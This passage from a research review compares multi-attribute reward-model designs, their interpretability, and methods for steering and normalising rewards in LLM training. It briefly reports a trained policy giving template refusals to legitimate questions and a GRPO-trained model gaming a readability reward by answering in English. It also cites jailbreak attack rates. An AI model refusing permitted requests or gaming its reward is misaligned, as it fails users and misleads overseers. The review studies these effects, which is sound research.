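Wen and colleagues attribute the sequential model's lower accuracy to errors in the early heads that carry over into the final score. A more basic problem is that the final network receives only the two attribute scores, not the query, so it can't determine which weights apply. If a response scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, the correct total is 1.1 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, but −0.1 with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The parallel model's third head receives the backbone's features, which contain information about the query. This could explain why the accuracy gap is 10.8 points for the weighted score but only 2.0 and 4.7 points for the individual attributes.

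The single head also uses those features, so comparing it with the parallel model is a better test of whether attribute labels help. The 17.2-point difference is much larger than in the other experiments covered so far. For example, VL-MDR gained 5.2 points from 21 labeled attributes without a gate.

Wen and colleagues then used each reward model to train a policy with GRPO, and GPT-4o judged the results. The helpfulness and harmlessness columns show win rates against the original model on BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL. The attack column shows how often jailbreaks succeeded on MM-SafetyBench. The last two columns come from SIUO, which tests models on harmless-looking images and questions that are dangerous in combination.

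| Policy | BeaverTails-V, helpful | BeaverTails-V, harmless | SPA-VL, helpful | SPA-VL, harmless | Successful attacks | SIUO, effective | SIUO, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 92.2 | 38.8 |
| Single | 13.9 | 29.1 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 37.3 | 46.7 | 41.9 |
| Sequential | 51.4 | 52.6 | 38.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 95.8 | 39.2 |
| Parallel | 62.7 | 67.9 | 87.2 | 87.9 | 31.7 | 95.2 | 63.5 |
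| Parallel, without the cold start | 58.5 | 65.1 | 67.6 | 53.0 | 38.8 | 94.6 | 59.9 |

The "parallel" row is identical to the result for the full Pragma-VL method, which includes a cold start, an extra stage that teaches the model to recognise risks in images before reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues don't say whether the single and sequential policies had this stage. If they didn't, the fair comparison is with the last row, which comes from a separate experiment. In that comparison, the parallel reward model still beats the sequential one on every measure in the table except SIUO effectiveness, but its lead on SPA-VL harmlessness falls from 39.6 points to 4.7. It also beats the single head on everything except successful attacks.

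The policy trained with the single head learned to give template refusals to both dangerous and legitimate questions, which blocked some attacks but made it much less helpful than the original model. That isn't typical of scalar reward models, since NVIDIA's single-score model greatly improved its policy on Arena Hard. The result may therefore reflect this reward model more than single heads in general. GPT-4o also supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, so a policy that learned GPT-4o's preferences would score well by both.

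Wen and colleagues give a theorem that parallel heads always have lower expected error than the other two designs. Like SMORM's second theorem, it relies on extra labels adding information about shared parameters. But the proof for the sequential design assumes that the second stage moves the parameters away from the best values for the attributes. In their experiment, they froze those parameters in the second stage, so the proof covers a different procedure from the one they tested.

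### IntelliReward: how much a frozen backbone loses

The experiment on frozen backbones comes from a reward model for a narrow task. Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) built it in *IntelliAsk* to train a policy to ask good questions about research papers, as a peer reviewer would. Expert annotators judged 572 question-paper pairs on three yes-or-no attributes: whether the question takes real thought to answer, whether it cites evidence from the paper, and whether it is grounded in the paper's content.

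Their reward model, IntelliReward, has one head per attribute on a frozen 20-billion-parameter language model, gpt-oss-20b. The heads are small transformers, the kind of network that language models use, instead of single linear layers. They read a pooled summary of the backbone's features over the last 50 tokens it generates. The table shows the average accuracy across the three attributes for different versions:

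| Heads | Features | Frozen backbone | Trained backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | No pooling | 62% | 63% |
| Simple network | Last 50 tokens | 65% | 67% |
| Small transformer | No pooling | 69% | 70% |
| Small transformer | Last 50 tokens | 72% | 73% |
| Small transformer | Last 128 tokens | 71% | 72% |

Training the backbone added only 1 or 2 points, while switching to transformer heads added 6 or 7. The frozen features evidently contained information that the simpler heads couldn't extract. If heads on a frozen backbone perform poorly, a developer can therefore try more powerful heads before retraining the backbone. However, such heads are less transparent than linear ones, in which each feature makes a fixed contribution to the score.

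The differences between frozen and trained backbones are too small to mean much. Even if the test had covered all 572 pairs, a 1-point difference would be about six judgements per attribute. The dataset also has few labels for training a backbone, so the gap could be wider on a larger one. Sharma and colleagues chose the frozen version, which trained in under 30 minutes on one GPU.

### Joint training against separate models

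Neither Pragma-VL nor IntelliReward was compared with separate models for each attribute. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) provide a closer test in *MENLO*. They collected human ratings of responses in 47 language varieties on fluency, tone, tone suited to the local culture, and factual accuracy about the local context. They then trained Qwen3-4B as a judge, either on all four dimensions together or on each one separately. The joint judge and the four single-dimension judges performed about equally on every dimension except local factual accuracy.

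Each response pair in this dataset has ratings on only one dimension, so the joint judge had roughly four times as much training data as a specialist. Since it mostly just matched the specialists, training on the other dimensions seems to have helped little, but it didn't do much harm either. Needing one model instead of four is still a large saving. These judges write out their assessments and have no attribute heads, so the result may not apply to models with attribute heads.

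SMORM's joint training did better than averaging the outputs of a scalar model and an attribute model trained separately. Zhang and colleagues also point out that using two models requires two passes per response. But their separate attribute model predicted all the attributes with one backbone, so this experiment doesn't test training a separate model for each attribute.

Fine-Grained RLHF (Wu, Hu et al., 2023) used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The relevance model scored parts of sentences, the factuality model scored whole sentences, and the completeness model scored the full answer. The policy trained on a weighted sum of the three scores. It did better than a policy trained on one overall preference score, but that score used different labels and came only at the end of each answer. The advantage could therefore come from more detailed feedback rather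 than from using separate models.

Research on other kinds of reward model helps explain why sharing can help or hurt. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) describes a reward model for robots that rates five qualities, such as task progress and stability, and ranks the options with a separate head. Shuffling the labels for three of these qualities lowered the share of cases in which the model picked the best option from 33.1% to 29.2%. The attribute labels must therefore have affected the ranking through the shared backbone. This doesn't prove that the correct labels helped, because wrong labels can do harm even where correct ones would add nothing.

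*Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (Wang, Xie and Nakayama, 2026) studied a video reward model with five linear heads on one backbone. When all five losses had equal weight, the model's scores had an average rank correlation of 68.26 with the reference ratings (100 is perfect). Two methods of rebalancing the losses gave correlations of 68.21 and 67.97. Removing examples whose labels looked unreliable for at least one attribute raised the correlation to 69.57, whereas removing examples that looked unreliable overall lowered it to 67.80.

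This suggests that bad labels for particular attributes were a bigger problem than the balance between losses. One video of a knight riding through fog had the lowest rating for matching its description, although it matched fairly well. When the researchers checked and corrected the most suspicious 1% of labels for this attribute, its correlation rose by 1.01 points. Correlations for the other four attributes changed by −0.28 to +0.32 points, so better labels for one attribute did little for the rest.

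### Choosing a layout

None of these studies trained all three layouts on the same language data, and most comparisons come from single experiments on small models. Cost and maintenance are therefore a better basis for choosing a layout than the small differences in accuracy.

A frozen backbone suits a developer who has a few hundred or a few thousand labels, or one who expects to change the list of attributes, since adding a head doesn't change any existing scores. ArmoRM's results show that this design can also be accurate if the backbone is already a good reward model.

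Joint training makes more sense when the attributes are related and there are enough labels to improve the backbone. But adding or relabeling one attribute can change all the scores. A developer who relies on a fixed cut-off, such as Llama 2's safety threshold of 0.15 or the zero point of Safe RLHF's cost model, would have to recheck it after each round of training.

A separate model is easiest to justify for safety. Its threshold stays valid when the developer retrains the helpfulness model, and it can score different text. DeepSeek's safety model, for example, scores the reasoning as well as the final answer. Separate models may also help when the models are small and the labels conflict, since giving harmlessness more weight reduced helpfulness accuracy much more in Anthropic's smallest model than in its largest. For the remaining attributes, such as correctness and completeness, a shared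 backbone is the sensible default. Using one safety model and one shared model takes two passes per response, regardless of the number of attributes.

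## What the attribute scores do and do not explain

Whichever layout a developer chooses, the reward model outputs a named score for each attribute, and researchers often call such a model interpretable. The word covers three separate questions:

- Does a score named "correctness" measure correctness, or something that usually comes with it?
- Do the scores and their weights account for the final ranking?
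- What inside the model produces each score?

Attribute scores can account exactly for how a reward model ranks responses and still be mislabeled. For example, if the correctness head actually responds to confident wording, the weighted sum still gives the exact ranking, but the effect of confident wording is attributed to correctness.

### Does a correctness score measure correctness?

To test this, researchers need some answers that differ only in content and others that differ only in style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides such a set for chat, mathematics, code and safety. In the first three categories, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answers, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the style of a stronger language model. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled several answers and used reference solutions or test programs to find a right one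 and a wrong one. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors, and people checked the results. In the safety category, the right response is to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless questions that sound alarming.

GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing each right version with each wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. The styles match in three pairs, the right answer has the more elaborate style in three, and the wrong answer does in the other three.

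In one example, URM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to an incorrect version. The correct sentence says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, while the incorrect one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The score rose to 4.66 when the incorrect version was extended with only a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

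Liu and colleagues used these answers to examine the correctness and verbosity scores of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. If the heads measured the attributes they are named for, right answers would score higher for correctness at any length, and long answers would score higher for verbosity whether or not they were right. The correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in the safety category. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

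Even the safety result doesn't show that the head measures factual correctness. A refusal makes few factual claims, and harmful instructions may be accurate, so a head that scores the refusal higher is probably responding to how appropriate the response is overall. That would be unsurprising in a model trained on HelpSteer2, whose annotators gave nearly the same ratings for correctness and helpfulness.

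The accuracy of the model's overall rankings shows a real but limited advantage. The table compares it with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model that led the benchmark. The last row also includes the safety category:

| Category | Nemotron, same style | Skywork, same style | Nemotron, wrong answer has fuller style | Skywork, wrong answer has fuller style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 75.4% | 80.0% | 52.1% | 33.9% |
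| Mathematics | 60.2% | 65.9% | 43.0% | 28.4% |
| Code | 60.5% | 56.9% | 48.5% | 30.7% |
| All four | 71.4% | 74.7% | 56.1% | 46.6% |

Style affected NVIDIA's model much less, but when both answers had the same style, it was slightly worse at identifying the correct one, despite having more than 40 times as many parameters. Across all nine pairings, the two models averaged 69.5% and 70.1%. In mathematics and code, NVIDIA's model still scored below chance when the wrong answer had the fuller style.

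A model also doesn't need attribute scores to avoid favouring a fuller style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model, scored 69.4% when the wrong answer had the fuller style. But it scored 57.5% when the right answer did, so it may favour short answers. The same-style pairs are therefore a better test of whether a model recognises correct content.

Liu and colleagues published these results in 2024. The 2025 SMORM experiments suggest that the problem depends on how the model is trained. After joint training with preference pairs, the correctness head no longer scored wrong answers higher than right ones, on average, when the right answer was more detailed.

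### What a weighted sum explains

Suppose a developer uses NVIDIA's published weights for the 340B model and wants to know why answer A beat answer B. The scores below are invented:

| Attribute | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.30 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.37 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
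| Complexity | 0.47 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.33 |

The contributions add up to 0.54, which is A's lead (5.38 against 4.84). The developer learns that technical language contributed more to A's lead than correctness did, and that the verbosity penalty offset much of the benefit. A scalar model with the same rankings would output only 5.38 and 4.84. The same subtraction works for ArmoRM, because its gate gives both responses to a prompt the same weights.

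Explaining why one answer beat another requires breaking down the difference between their scores, not either total. Coherence supplies about a third of each answer's total here, but none of the difference between them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a response whose high score is 60% due to its length. This breaks down a total, so it doesn't explain why that response beat another one, which may have been just as long.

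The weights are much harder to interpret than the contributions when scores rise and fall together. Call the helpfulness score h and the correctness score c, and suppose they have equal spreads and a correlation ρ. With weights of 0.30 and 0.74, their part of the total is 0.30h + 0.74c. Swapping the weights gives 0.74h + 0.30c. For weights a and b, the correlation between the original and swapped sums is

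(2ab + ρ(a² + b²)) / (a² + b² + 2abρ)

If ρ is 0.94, as it is for the human ratings in HelpSteer2, the result is 0.99, so the two sets of weights would produce nearly the same rankings. If the scores were uncorrelated, the result would be 0.70, and the choice between the two sets would matter much more.

A weight is how much the total changes when one score rises by 1 point and the others stay the same, but correlated scores rarely change alone. If a factual error lowers both helpfulness and correctness by 1 point, the total falls by 1.04 under either set of weights. The combined weight on the two attributes is therefore much more informative than how it is split between them.

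### What inside the model produces a score

An accurate correctness score doesn't show how the model recognised the error. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) point out that splitting the reward into attributes gives more information about the output but doesn't explain why the model assigned each score.

The experiments in *reward-lens* use the library to try to trace scores from ArmoRM and a newer version of the scalar Skywork model back to parts of each model's backbone. Both models have 32 layers, each with two parts: attention, which moves information between words, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms the features at each word. Each part adds its output to a running feature vector. The head multiplies the final vector by its weights, so the score is the sum of one contribution from each of the 64 parts,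 one from the input, and a constant. Computing these contributions is called linear attribution.

The sum is exact, but a part's contribution can differ from its effect on the score. Imagine a backbone with two parts. The first detects politeness and writes 2 into a feature that the head does not use. The second reads that feature, triples it, and writes 6 into a feature that the head adds to the score. Linear attribution assigns 0 to the first part and 6 to the second. But setting the first part's output to 0 also makes the second part's output 0, so the score falls by 6.

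Activation patching measures this kind of effect. A researcher runs the model on the preferred response but replaces one part's output with what that part produced for the rejected response, then records how much the score changes. The author of *reward-lens* did this for all 64 parts and compared the ranking by attribution with the ranking by patching. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two methods agree perfectly:

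| Category of test pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Linear attribution did not predict which parts mattered causally in either model. On the helpfulness pair, the MLP in Skywork's last layer made the largest direct contribution, 5.6 points, but the MLP in the first layer had the largest patching effect, 30.3 points. That fits the two-part example, since every later layer depends on the first.

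However, the evidence is thin because each correlation comes from a single pair of responses. The result also depends on the measure, since using an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation gives 0.42 for ArmoRM's correctness pair. Patching is also problematic because a 30-point change is far larger than the average gap of 6.4 points between preferred and rejected responses in Skywork's helpfulness pairs. Swapping the first layer's output probably scrambled the input to later layers, because the two responses have different words in the same positions.

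The experiment also provides little evidence about ArmoRM's individual attributes. "Correctness" in the table is a category of RewardBench pairs, not ArmoRM's correctness head, and the analysis averaged all 19 heads instead of weighting them with the gate. The library can analyse each head separately, so a researcher could repeat the test on the correctness head alone.

A further comparison used the ten parts that contributed most in each category. Skywork's lists were nearly the same across categories, with an overlap of 0.82 to 1.00 (1 means identical), while ArmoRM's overlap was 0.43 to 0.67. *reward-lens* presents this as a difference between a single-score model and a multi-objective one. But ArmoRM's heads use a frozen backbone, so they could only change which features count towards the score, not how the backbone computes them. The difference might also come from the two backbones'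 earlier training.

### Explaining a scalar model afterwards

Researchers can also study attributes without building them into the reward model. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced MRMBench, a benchmark that trains a small linear classifier, called a probe, on a frozen reward model's features for each of six qualities: harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes. If a probe can tell harmful responses from harmless ones, the features must contain information about harm.

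On the easier version of the benchmark, which has two classes per quality, ArmoRM averaged 76.6% and FsfairX, the scalar model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone, averaged 76.4%. On the harder version, which has three classes, their results were identical for all six qualities. The probes replace the original heads, so this test compares only the frozen features, which the two models share. It shows that a scalar model's features can support attribute predictions about as well as ArmoRM's can, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of ArmoRM's own heads.

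It is less clear how much information the features contain, because always giving the most common answer scores well on this benchmark. In the two-class training data for complexity, 12,016 of 13,875 responses have the label "basic". Two small reward models, of 2 and 3 billion parameters, had nearly identical results on every quality, including 54.5% each on harmlessness, probably because their probes always gave the most common answer. If so, that strategy averages about 74.5%, only 2 points below ArmoRM. ArmoRM most clearly beat it on harmlessness, with 83.2%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Huo and colleagues included as a baseline without reward-model training, reached 77.1% on harmlessness.

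An accurate probe for a quality doesn't show that the reward depends on that quality. Suppose a backbone has one feature for harm and one for tone, and the reward head gives harm a weight of 0 and tone a weight of 1. A probe could then detect harm perfectly, although harm has no effect on the reward.

Huo and colleagues also tried to identify which qualities affect a particular score. They averaged the feature vectors of labeled examples to get reference points, such as one for harmful responses, and measured how far a new response lies from each. A response to "How to make a pipe bomb?" lies close to the harmlessness reference points, which they take as a sign that the reward relies on harmlessness. But closeness doesn't show what the reward relies on, because the distance counts every feature equally, including those the reward head gives no weight. Some responses were far from every reference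 point, and Huo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the reward depends on for these.

The distances were still useful as a warning sign. When PPO skipped responses that were far from every reference point, the policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when PPO skipped the same number at random. This may have worked just because the method detects unfamiliar responses, for which any reward model is less reliable, and not because of the named qualities. In a follow-up test, using one reference point per quality, which can't separate harmful from harmless responses, gave almost the same win rate as using two (63.0% against 63.5%).

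Jiang and colleagues' contrastive explanations come closer to showing what a preference depends on, because they are based on changing a response and checking whether the reward model's preference flips. GPT-4o rewrites the preferred response to make it worse on one of 15 attributes, or the rejected response to make it better, while changing as little else as possible. In one example, where a user asks for advice about a school exam, harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowered its score but left it ahead, whereas making it encourage cheating put it behind.

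The share of edits that flip the preference, averaged over many pairs, indicates how sensitive a model is to each attribute. Jiang and colleagues compared three reward models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters. Only one had been trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and on those data it reacted most strongly when a preferred response became more harmful. The method thus detected a difference that the researchers already knew about.

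It also found a fault that nobody had planted. When a user asked about betting on dog fights, making the model's preferred answer disrespectful to the user raised that answer's score. Two reward models with 8 billion parameters also sometimes preferred disrespectful versions. None of HelpSteer's five attributes covers respect, so NVIDIA's scores would not include a separate one for this fault.

The edits must change only the intended attribute, which is hard to guarantee. When GPT-4o rewrites an answer to be more informative, it usually makes the answer longer too. Flip rates also depend on how close the two responses' scores were to begin with, since an edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 1 point reverses a lead of 0.5 but not a lead of 2. Often no edit reverses the preference. Jiang and colleagues found preference-reversing edits to both responses for only 33% of HelpSteer2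 pairs, compared with 69% for Anthropic's harmlessness data and 80% for its helpfulness data.

The concept names used in these methods can also be misleading. One test in *reward-lens* estimates a direction in the features for a concept, such as confidence, adds that direction to a response's features, and measures the change in score. In Skywork, adding the confidence direction raised the score by 0.77 points per unit, and adding the direction for hedging, which is nearly the opposite of confidence, raised it by 0.71. Both directions may include something else that raises the score, such as more polished writing.

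### What built-in scores add

Attribute heads produce their scores in the same pass as the reward, so a developer can record them for every response during reinforcement learning. If complexity scores rose while correctness scores fell, that would be an early sign of trouble. Patching and Jiang and colleagues' method are too slow for this. Patching every part of Skywork took about 30 minutes for one pair of responses, and Jiang and colleagues' method generates up to 30 edited responses for each comparison. Probes are fast once trained, but they need labeled data just as heads do. They also show only what the features contain, while the heads' scores contribute to the total reward.

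Built-in scores also keep the annotators' rating scale, whereas a direction found afterwards has no natural zero or unit.

Neither advantage helps if a head doesn't measure the attribute it is named after, and contrastive edits are a good way to check. Jiang and colleagues applied them only to overall preferences, but a developer could apply them to each head. Changing one date in a history answer to a wrong one should lower the correctness score and leave verbosity unchanged, while adding a redundant sentence should raise verbosity and leave correctness unchanged. A developer could use this test to find out which heads are reliable before changing their weights.

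## Steering a model by changing the weights

A developer who wants a more cautious or less wordy model can change the attribute weights without retraining the reward model. Best-of-n sampling then selects answers using the new weights, but a policy already trained with the old weights keeps its behaviour.

The simplest approach is to train a new policy for each setting of the weights. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) trained 11 policies for two objectives and 21 for three as a reference for their own method. With weights in steps of 0.2, the number of possible settings rises from 21 for three objectives to 126 for five. Most researchers working on steering therefore look for ways to train once and change the weights when the model is used.

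### Requesting attribute values

NVIDIA's SteerLM (2023) puts the attribute ratings in the prompt. Each training example pairs a prompt and a set of ratings, such as "helpfulness 4, verbosity 1", with a response that has those ratings. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the policy to write responses that match the ratings, and a user can later request different ratings. The user requests a level of each attribute instead of stating how much it matters. Some combinations make little sense, such as correctness 4 with helpfulness 0, and the policy will have seen few examples of them.

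Rewards-in-Context (RiC, 2024) also puts the user's preferences in the prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2025) tested it on the five HelpSteer attributes in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*. When they raised the weights on complexity and verbosity from 0.2 to 0.33 each, RiC's verbosity score rose from 43.8 to 49.9.

### Mixing policies trained on single rewards

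Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one policy per reward from the same starting model and then takes a weighted average of the policies' parameters. If a parameter is 0.2 in the helpfulness policy and 0.6 in the safety policy, weighting the policies 0.75 and 0.25 gives 0.3. Five attributes require only five training runs, and the averaged policy is no slower than an ordinary one.

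The best mixture for a user who values two rewards equally isn't necessarily half of each policy. Kong and colleagues compared mixtures that copied the user's preference weights with the best available mixtures. On a summarization task, copying the weights lost up to 24.7% of the attainable weighted score.

Two later methods mix the policies more flexibly. Both store each policy as a LoRA adapter, called an expert, on a shared model. HoE, proposed by Li, Du and colleagues, also merges adapters to create experts for particular combinations of rewards. Small networks called routers then set how much each expert contributes to the current text. If single-reward policies already exist, only the routers need training. With equal weights on the HelpSteer attributes, HoE's five scores averaged 62.1, compared with 58.2 for rewarded soups.

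Evolutionary Soups uses a small gating network to mix policies in different proportions in each layer of the model, whereas ArmoRM's gate weights reward scores. Kong and colleagues start with random gating networks, combine and alter them at random, and keep those that offer the best trade-offs. The user's weights then select one of these networks. The search keeps at most 20 networks for two objectives and 40 for three, so the user chooses from a limited set of trade-offs.

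On a task that balances helpfulness against safety, Evolutionary Soups had the highest average weighted score of the steerable methods, 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a task that balances helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, training a separate policy for each setting did better than Evolutionary Soups. Kong and colleagues attribute this gap to the frozen experts, which limit what any mixture of them can do.

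### Combining predictions as the model writes

A policy can also be steered by combining several sets of predictions for the next word. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train one "positive" policy per reward and one "negative" policy that learns what bad responses look like on any reward. The policies share a language model and differ in a short learned prefix. Each gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and their method, PRISM, adds these up:

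combined logit = α₁z₁ + … + αₖzₖ − γz₋

Here z₁ to zₖ are the positive policies' logits, z₋ is the negative policy's, and the weights satisfy α₁ + … + αₖ − γ = 1. Suppose the helpfulness policy gives words X and Y logits of 2 and 1, the safety policy gives them 0 and 3, and the negative policy gives them 4 and 0. With α = (1.0, 0.1) and γ = 0.1, X's combined logit is 1.6 and Y's is 1.3. Changing α to (0.85, 0.25) makes X's 1.3 and Y's 1.6, so Y becomes more likely than X.

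Liang and colleagues tested the weights on a tool-use task with rewards for correctness, format and length. They gave one reward a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Correctness, format accuracy and reasoning length were each highest when their own reward had the largest weight.

The evidence that PRISM also trains better policies is mixed. On science questions with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, PRISM scored 62.7 overall, against 45.0 for the best alternative, but much of this lead came from following the required answer format. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the reported lead of 8.0 points depends on an average that doesn't match the three scores it is meant to summarize. Recalculating it the same way as the other averages reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. PRISM also must run every policy for each word, so its computation grows with the number of rewards.

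*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) presents RMOD, an algorithm that sets the weights while the model writes. RMOD generates 16 candidate continuations of 16 tokens each and predicts what each reward will be at the end of the response. It then shifts weight towards the lowest predicted rewards and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted total.

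Suppose continuation A has predicted scores of 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for helpfulness, and continuation B has 0.7 and 0.4. With equal weights, A scores higher, at 0.60 to B's 0.55. Helpfulness has the lower score in both, so RMOD moves the weight to helpfulness and chooses B.

Son and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge each method's responses against the original model's, comparing the lower of each response's helpfulness and harmlessness scores. RMOD won 59.1% of the time, and the same procedure with equal weights won 57.6%. The gain is small, and both methods are slow. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, about ten times as long as the original model. A policy fine-tuned on RMOD's responses won 57.9% of the time at the original speed, but its trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness is fixed again.

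### What a weighted sum cannot select

Suppose three policies have these average scores on two objectives:

- Policy A: (1, 0)
- Policy B: (0, 1)
- Policy C: (0.45, 0.45)

All three are on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. If the weights are w and 1 − w, A's total is w, B's is 1 − w and C's is always 0.45. For any w, A or B totals at least 0.5, so no choice of weights gives C the highest total.

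This limit matters less if the developer cares only about averages and can mix policies at random. Using A for half of the prompts and B for the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both objectives. Chittepu and colleagues show that in Safe RLHF, a limit on average cost can't beat the right fixed weight. Their result also assumes that any policy is possible, including mixtures. But a user who needs an answer that is both safe and helpful gains nothing from a policy that gives safe answers to some prompts and helpful answers to others. Real training also searches a restricted set of policies, which may not include a good mixture.

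Tchebycheff scalarization can select C. It measures how far each policy falls short of the best possible score on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by that objective's weight, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights and a best score of 1, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for A and B, and 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 for C. The method selects C whenever the weight on the first objective is between about 0.36 and 0.64. At a weight of 0.8 it selects A, whose largest weighted shortfall is 0.2, compared with 0.44 for C.

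Maximising the lowest score, as RMOD aims to do, also selects C. So does requiring at least 0.4 on both objectives. Evolutionary search can keep C because it compares whole sets of scores instead of totals, but choosing a policy by a weighted sum with the user's weights still won't select C. Kong and colleagues therefore also test selection by the Tchebycheff rule. Rewarded soups might produce a policy like C by averaging A and B, although the method doesn't search for one.

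HoE trains its routers with Tchebycheff scalarization. When Li, Du and colleagues used a weighted sum instead, the policy often drifted towards the extremes and training became less stable. Kong and colleagues report that Evolutionary Soups improved on other steerable methods by about 20% on the Tchebycheff measure. They attribute the improvement partly to evolution, because replacing it with gradient descent gave much worse trade-offs. But they took the gradient-descent results from HoE and explained them as a failure of weighted sums, which HoE was designed to avoid, so the comparison doesn't show why evolution did better.

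### Equal weights, unequal influence

The weights in a sum also don't determine how much each reward affects training. With GRPO, a reward that is nearly the same for every response to a prompt hardly affects which ones training reinforces. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out the size of this effect. For uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward i and GRPO's training signal is

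σᵢ / √(σ₁² + … + σₖ²)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy mostly learns to raise the second reward, even though both have a weight of 1.

MO-GRPO addresses this by applying GRPO's normalisation to each reward separately before adding them together. Both correlations in the example then become 0.71. Multiplying a reward by 10 no longer changes anything, so developers can combine reward models with different scales.

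Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When asked to translate into Japanese, Llama-3.2-3B trained with ordinary GRPO learned to raise its readability score by writing in English. When the target language was Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, did no better than GRPO, at 70.7%.

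A penalty for using the wrong language also fixed most of the problem, reducing non-Chinese outputs to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO. GPT-4o-mini then preferred the trained model to the original in 71.5% of comparisons with GRPO and 74.0% with MO-GRPO, so normalisation adds much less when the reward has no such loophole.

Normalisation also can't resolve a real conflict between rewards. In a test that combined a reward model favouring long answers with a reward for staying near a reference length, MO-GRPO barely changed either score. For Qwen2.5-3B, the reward model's score went from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length score from 0.42 to 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter, but training achieved very little.

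GDPO, from Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, does the same and then rescales the total across the whole training batch. Over five runs on a tool-use task, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average accuracy from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. When DeepSeek-R1-1.5B was also rewarded for short answers, its accuracy on AIME was 23.1% with GRPO and 29.4% with GDPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, but with far more overlong answers.

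Separate normalisation changes what the weights mean. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, includes a proof that responses with the same weighted sum can then receive different training signals. The table shows this for four responses, with equal weights on correctness and brevity:

| Response | Correct | Brief | Sum | Signal if summed first | Signal if normalised separately |
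|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Normalisation makes correctness count for more because only one response is correct, while two are brief. This helps when the rarer success is the more important one. But normalisation also enlarges differences that don't matter. If a group's safety scores run only from 0.98 to 0.99, dividing by their standard deviation gives them as much influence as scores that run from 0 to 1.

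Ichihara and colleagues also tried measuring each reward's average and standard deviation once, before training, and keeping them fixed. This avoided reward hacking too and did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. A sensible scale therefore seems to matter more than recalculating it for every group, although fixed values can become inaccurate when the prompts change.

Other results on separate normalisation are mixed. In *Two is better than one*, separate normalisation kept a small model near its peak accuracy, while accuracy with a plain sum peaked early and then declined. In *What Broke & Why*, none of the four versions of GDPO beat a method that gives the other rewards only for correct answers. One version was unstable and another ran out of memory, so these failures are weak evidence against normalisation itself. But normalising the rewards doesn't stop an easy reward from displacing a hard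 one, as Li, Woo and colleagues' experiments showed.

### Side effects of moving a weight

Li, Du and colleagues' HelpSteer test is a useful check on side effects because it reports all five attributes. The table shows how each score changed when the weights on complexity and verbosity rose from 0.2 to 0.33 each and the other three fell from 0.2 to 0.11. Multi-objective decoding, from 2024, combines the logits of separately trained policies:

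| Method | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +3.2 | +2.4 |
| RiC | −3.8 | −8.3 | −4.4 | +2.9 | +6.1 |
| Multi-objective decoding | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1.0 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
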